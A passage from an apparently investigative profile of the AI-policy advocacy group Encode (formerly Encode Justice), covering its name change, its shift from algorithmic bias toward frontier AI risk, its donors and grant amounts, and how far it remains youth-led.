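Within about a year, the group had dropped "Justice" from its name. Its court brief and press release of late December 2024 both used "Encode". A list of grants from a funding round in the second half of 2024 still used the full name, which suggests that the change came late that year, although such lists can be out of date. An undated biography on the group's old website still describes Revanur as president of Encode Justice and a student at Stanford University.

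Encode does not seem to have explained its name change publicly. In 2023 the group was a project of Future Incubator, an organization that handles money and legal paperwork for youth groups and belongs to the progressive network March On. By 2025 Encode had its own corporation, and it may have changed its name because setting one up was a convenient time to do so.

The change may also have been meant for Republicans, who were about to control both houses of Congress. To many of them, "justice" suggests a progressive group. Encode described its policies as "bipartisan" in the press release and "commonsense, bipartisan" in the lobbying report. This explanation fits the group's work in Washington, but it is a guess.

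### How its account of itself changed

The first column of this table draws on Metz and on InfluenceWatch, which quoted the group's website from that period. The other two columns use Encode's own words.

| | 2021 | December 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is | A network run by high school students | "America's leading youth voice" on AI policy | "A small advocacy team" |
| What it wants | Technology that will uplift people and not oppress them | Human-centered AI and American technological leadership | AI that works "for the American people" |
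| Harms it stresses | Algorithms as "tools of oppression" in policing, courts, health care, schools and immigration | Catastrophic risks, AI in nuclear weapons systems, sexual exploitation | Bioweapons, harm to children, lost liberty, AI escaping human control |
| Racial bias | Central | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Central | Not mentioned | Not mentioned by name |

In its early years, Encode named the groups of people it thought AI was hurting. Its blog headlines included "How the Racism Baked Into Technology Hurts Teens" and one accusing immigration authorities of rigging an algorithm to keep immigrants in jail. In 2026 its home page referred to "everyday people", children and Americans in general. The page also mentioned the erosion of "individual liberty", which could include surveillance, but it did not specifically mention face-recognition cameras.

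In a December 2024 press release, Encode promised to maintain "American dominance", an even sharper break with its earlier language. Seven months before, in AI 2030, its leaders had asked for a global authority to limit dangerous AI. A country can try to lead in a technology and still negotiate limits on it, as the United States did with nuclear weapons, but the two aims conflict if the fear of falling behind makes governments reluctant to accept limits. In the same press release, Encode defended OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival, which was meant to prevent this problem among companies. By August 2026, Encode had removed the phrase "American dominance" from its home page, leaving a milder emphasis on the American people.

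"Pro-human pro-AI", another phrase on the 2026 home page, is less of a departure. It counters the suspicion that the group is against technology, as Revanur intended the original name to do. But the group's stated goal for AI has shifted from justice in how systems treat different people to benefits for people as a whole.

Not all of Encode's donors adopted its new self-description at once. On February 1, 2025, the Future of Life Institute described Encode's members as young people working for a future in which "human-centered" AI fulfills its potential. Four days later, a youth fund called Encode a coalition of young activists "fighting for human rights, accountability, and justice" with a global network of volunteers. The fund had used the same description in 2023, so it may have reused old text. Still, for at least a few weeks, Encode was publicly described both as a voice for American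 dominance and as a global justice coalition.

These changes partly support the objection that Encode has left its first cause. When the group was adding catastrophic risk to its agenda, Revanur told Drollette that it was shifting toward the new threats "while at the same time not losing sight" of present ones, and Gandhi made the same promise during the debate over SB 1047. Encode has since signed letters about present harms and defended states' power to pass laws on discrimination. But by 2026, neither bias nor surveillance was among the few priorities on its home page.

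### Who paid for the work

Encode's early funding was small or came from donors with broad social aims. By 2021 the We Are Family Foundation, which supports young activists, had given $5,000. Omidyar Network was the main funder in May 2023, according to Politico. That August, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund's *Young Leaders in Technology Granted $2 Million* (2023) named Encode Justice among 26 recipients. Omidyar Network and the Archewell Foundation, founded by Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, helped pay for the fund. The fund's announcement of its second round, *RT Youth Power Fund Selects New Cohort of Youth Leaders* (2025), included Encode again.

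Frontier safety donors appear in the dated records from 2024 onward. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $250,000, which the institute's *2024 Grants* includes among the 2024 awards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a smaller sum in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and a much larger one in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

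| Donor | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| We Are Family Foundation | By 2021 | $5,000 |
| Omidyar Network | By 2023 | Not stated |
| Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund | 2023 | A share of $2 million for 26 groups |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $50,000 recommended |
| Future of Life Institute | 2024 | $250,000 recommended |
| Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund | 2025 | Between $50,000 and $125,000 |
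| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $516,000 recommended |
| Heising-Simons Foundation | Undated; on Encode's list in 2026 | Not stated |
| Archewell Foundation | Undated; on Encode's list in 2026 | Not stated, apart from its support for the youth fund |

The three recommendations from safety donors total $816,000. The youth fund said its awards ranged from $50,000 to $125,000, so its two grants probably totaled no more than $250,000. Among the grants with known amounts, safety money is more than three times youth money. That ratio might not hold for the whole budget, because a large gift from Omidyar Network or Heising-Simons would change it.

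The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes unusual detail about how it makes decisions. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the money for these rounds. Evaluators estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decided how much to defer to each evaluator. Software combined these judgments into proposed grants. In 2025 Tallinn could also adjust the proposals before setting the final amounts. The evaluators worked in three tracks, Main, Freedom and Fairness, and all three could consider every eligible application.

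In 2025 the Freedom evaluators recommended $504,000 of Encode's $516,000, and the Main evaluators recommended the other $12,000. The Fairness evaluators recommended nothing, as in 2024. They had much less money to recommend than the other tracks and recommended nothing for most organizations on the 2025 list, though they may also not have seen Encode as a group that worked on fairness. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cautioned that evaluators had often looked beyond their track's theme, which made the track labels less meaningful.

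Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, was one of the three Freedom evaluators in 2025. He later published a long account of the subpoena dispute between Encode and OpenAI. The fund doesn't say how each evaluator rated Encode, but Mowshowitz's role in judging its funding application was relevant to readers of that account.

In April 2026 the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund (2026) announced its third set of grantees. The 24 grantees included Design It For Us, Encode's partner on the SB 53 letter, but not Encode. The fund gave no reason, and Encode may not have applied. Encode had just been recommended for half a million dollars, so it had less need of a grant of $50,000 to $100,000. By then it was also describing itself more as a small team of advocates than as a youth movement.

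### The money Encode refuses

Encode says on its home page that it does not accept funding from "corporations, foreign governments, or executives at top AI companies." The rule keeps it from depending directly on the companies it wants regulated. Encode can also cite the rule when critics argue, as they often do in debates over frontier safety, that talk of catastrophe serves the large developers.

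The rule covers an AI company's executives but not its investors, and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53. It also doesn't mention corporate money that reaches Encode through another charity. Pinterest was one of the youth fund's backers when the fund renewed Encode's grant in 2025. Pinterest is not a frontier developer, and its share of one modest grant was probably small, but as a social media company it has a financial interest in child-safety law. Encode may have adopted the rule after that grant.

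Encode could remove much of the doubt by publishing the amounts and dates of donations. Its home page includes two versions of its donor statement, perhaps for different screen sizes. The longer one lists seven donors, including the two safety donors, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The shorter one lists the first three, the youth fund, Archewell and Heising-Simons, followed by "and others". The list may have been cut in that order only to save space, but someone who saw only the shorter version would not learn that the two safety donors support the group.

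### Is Encode a front for its donors?

Two critics have specifically questioned Encode's funding, and both had reasons to be hostile. OpenAI, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, suspected that he was behind the group. InfluenceWatch is a project of the Capital Research Center, a conservative organization that tracks the money behind liberal causes. In 2023 it stressed Encode Justice's support from the "left-leaning" Omidyar Network, its tie to March On, and Revanur's internship with Cori Bush, a Democratic congresswoman.

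InfluenceWatch gave good evidence that Encode came out of progressive politics, but not that a donor chose its positions. It also accused the group of seeking "censorship" of AI, but the policies it described were mostly audits, limits on surveillance and a ban on government use of facial recognition, none of which restricts what people may say.

One can use the grant records to examine another suspicion, that Encode is a front for donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has put much of it into AI safety. A front hides who makes its decisions, so having a rich supporter is not enough to make a group a front.

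Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute, so Encode's two known safety donors are not fully independent of each other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supported several of Encode's partners. In 2025 it recommended $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, and $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of SB 1047. It recommended $150,000 for LASST, whose founder signed Encode's brief against OpenAI. Encode's general counsel, Calvin, came from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Given these ties, legislators have reason not to treat the groups' support for the same bill as wholly independent.

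The timing suggests that safety donors helped Encode grow once it already shared their concern, rather than creating it or buying its change of agenda. Omidyar Network was still the main funder when Encode announced its pivot in 2023, and Encode was already sponsoring SB 1047 by April 2024, before the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round that year. The Future of Life Institute's grant also dates from 2024, months after it and Encode had written to Congress together.

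Both donors gave Encode what they call general support, which it can spend as it likes, so no grant on record required it to work on frontier models. But a director planning next year's budget will notice which work attracts half a million dollars and which attracts $50,000, and this could gradually make Encode more of a frontier safety group.

Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored both California bills, is not on either of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published lists. The coalition against the moratorium also included many groups from outside AI safety, and the donors' names were public, on Encode's website or their own. Encode probably relies heavily on money from AI safety donors, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that somebody else secretly runs it.

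### Who leads a youth-led group

Its members' youth brought Encode attention that few small advocacy groups get, including a White House invitation and a place for Revanur on TIME's list of influential people in AI. It is fair to ask whether the young members made the decisions or mainly helped publicize them.

Students plainly ran Encode in 2021, since they filled the whole executive team. Young people still run it, although they are no longer in high school. Revanur was 21 in August 2026. Gandhi and Billen, the co-executive directors, helped write AI 2030 when all five of its authors were between 19 and 22, so by August 2026 both were in their early or middle twenties. Few organizations that negotiate bills with governors' offices have leaders that young.

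Leading a group while young is different from speaking for young people, and Revanur used to claim both roles. When Drollette asked whether she was an exception in an apathetic generation, she replied that she was not just one individual, because "a movement of 900 high school and college students" stood behind her. Profiles of the group don't describe members electing leaders or voting on positions, so even then it was unclear how far she represented them. Encode's home page now mentions no membership, which leaves less basis for the claim. Encode wrote its letter on SB 53 jointly with Design It For Us, which still calls itself youth-led. Revanur had belonged to that group's core team in 2023.

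In May 2023 she told The Williams Record that leadership should stay with "a true young person" and that she should not hold it for life. The newspaper took this to mean that she should hand over to someone younger soon. Three years later she was still president. She had named no date for leaving and was still younger than most people who start such organizations, so she had not broken a promise. But her closest colleagues in the leadership were about her age and had worked with her since at least 2024, rather than being a new generation of students.

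Encode seems to have dropped the "youth" label before anyone could hold it to that standard. In August 2026 the word appeared on its home page only in the name of the youth fund. The label had probably become less useful. Being 16 helped Revanur get a first meeting with a senator's staff, but a group that drafts bills and argues over incident reports also has to persuade people that it knows the law. If the label had been purely for publicity, Encode would have had good reason to keep using it while its leaders were in their twenties.
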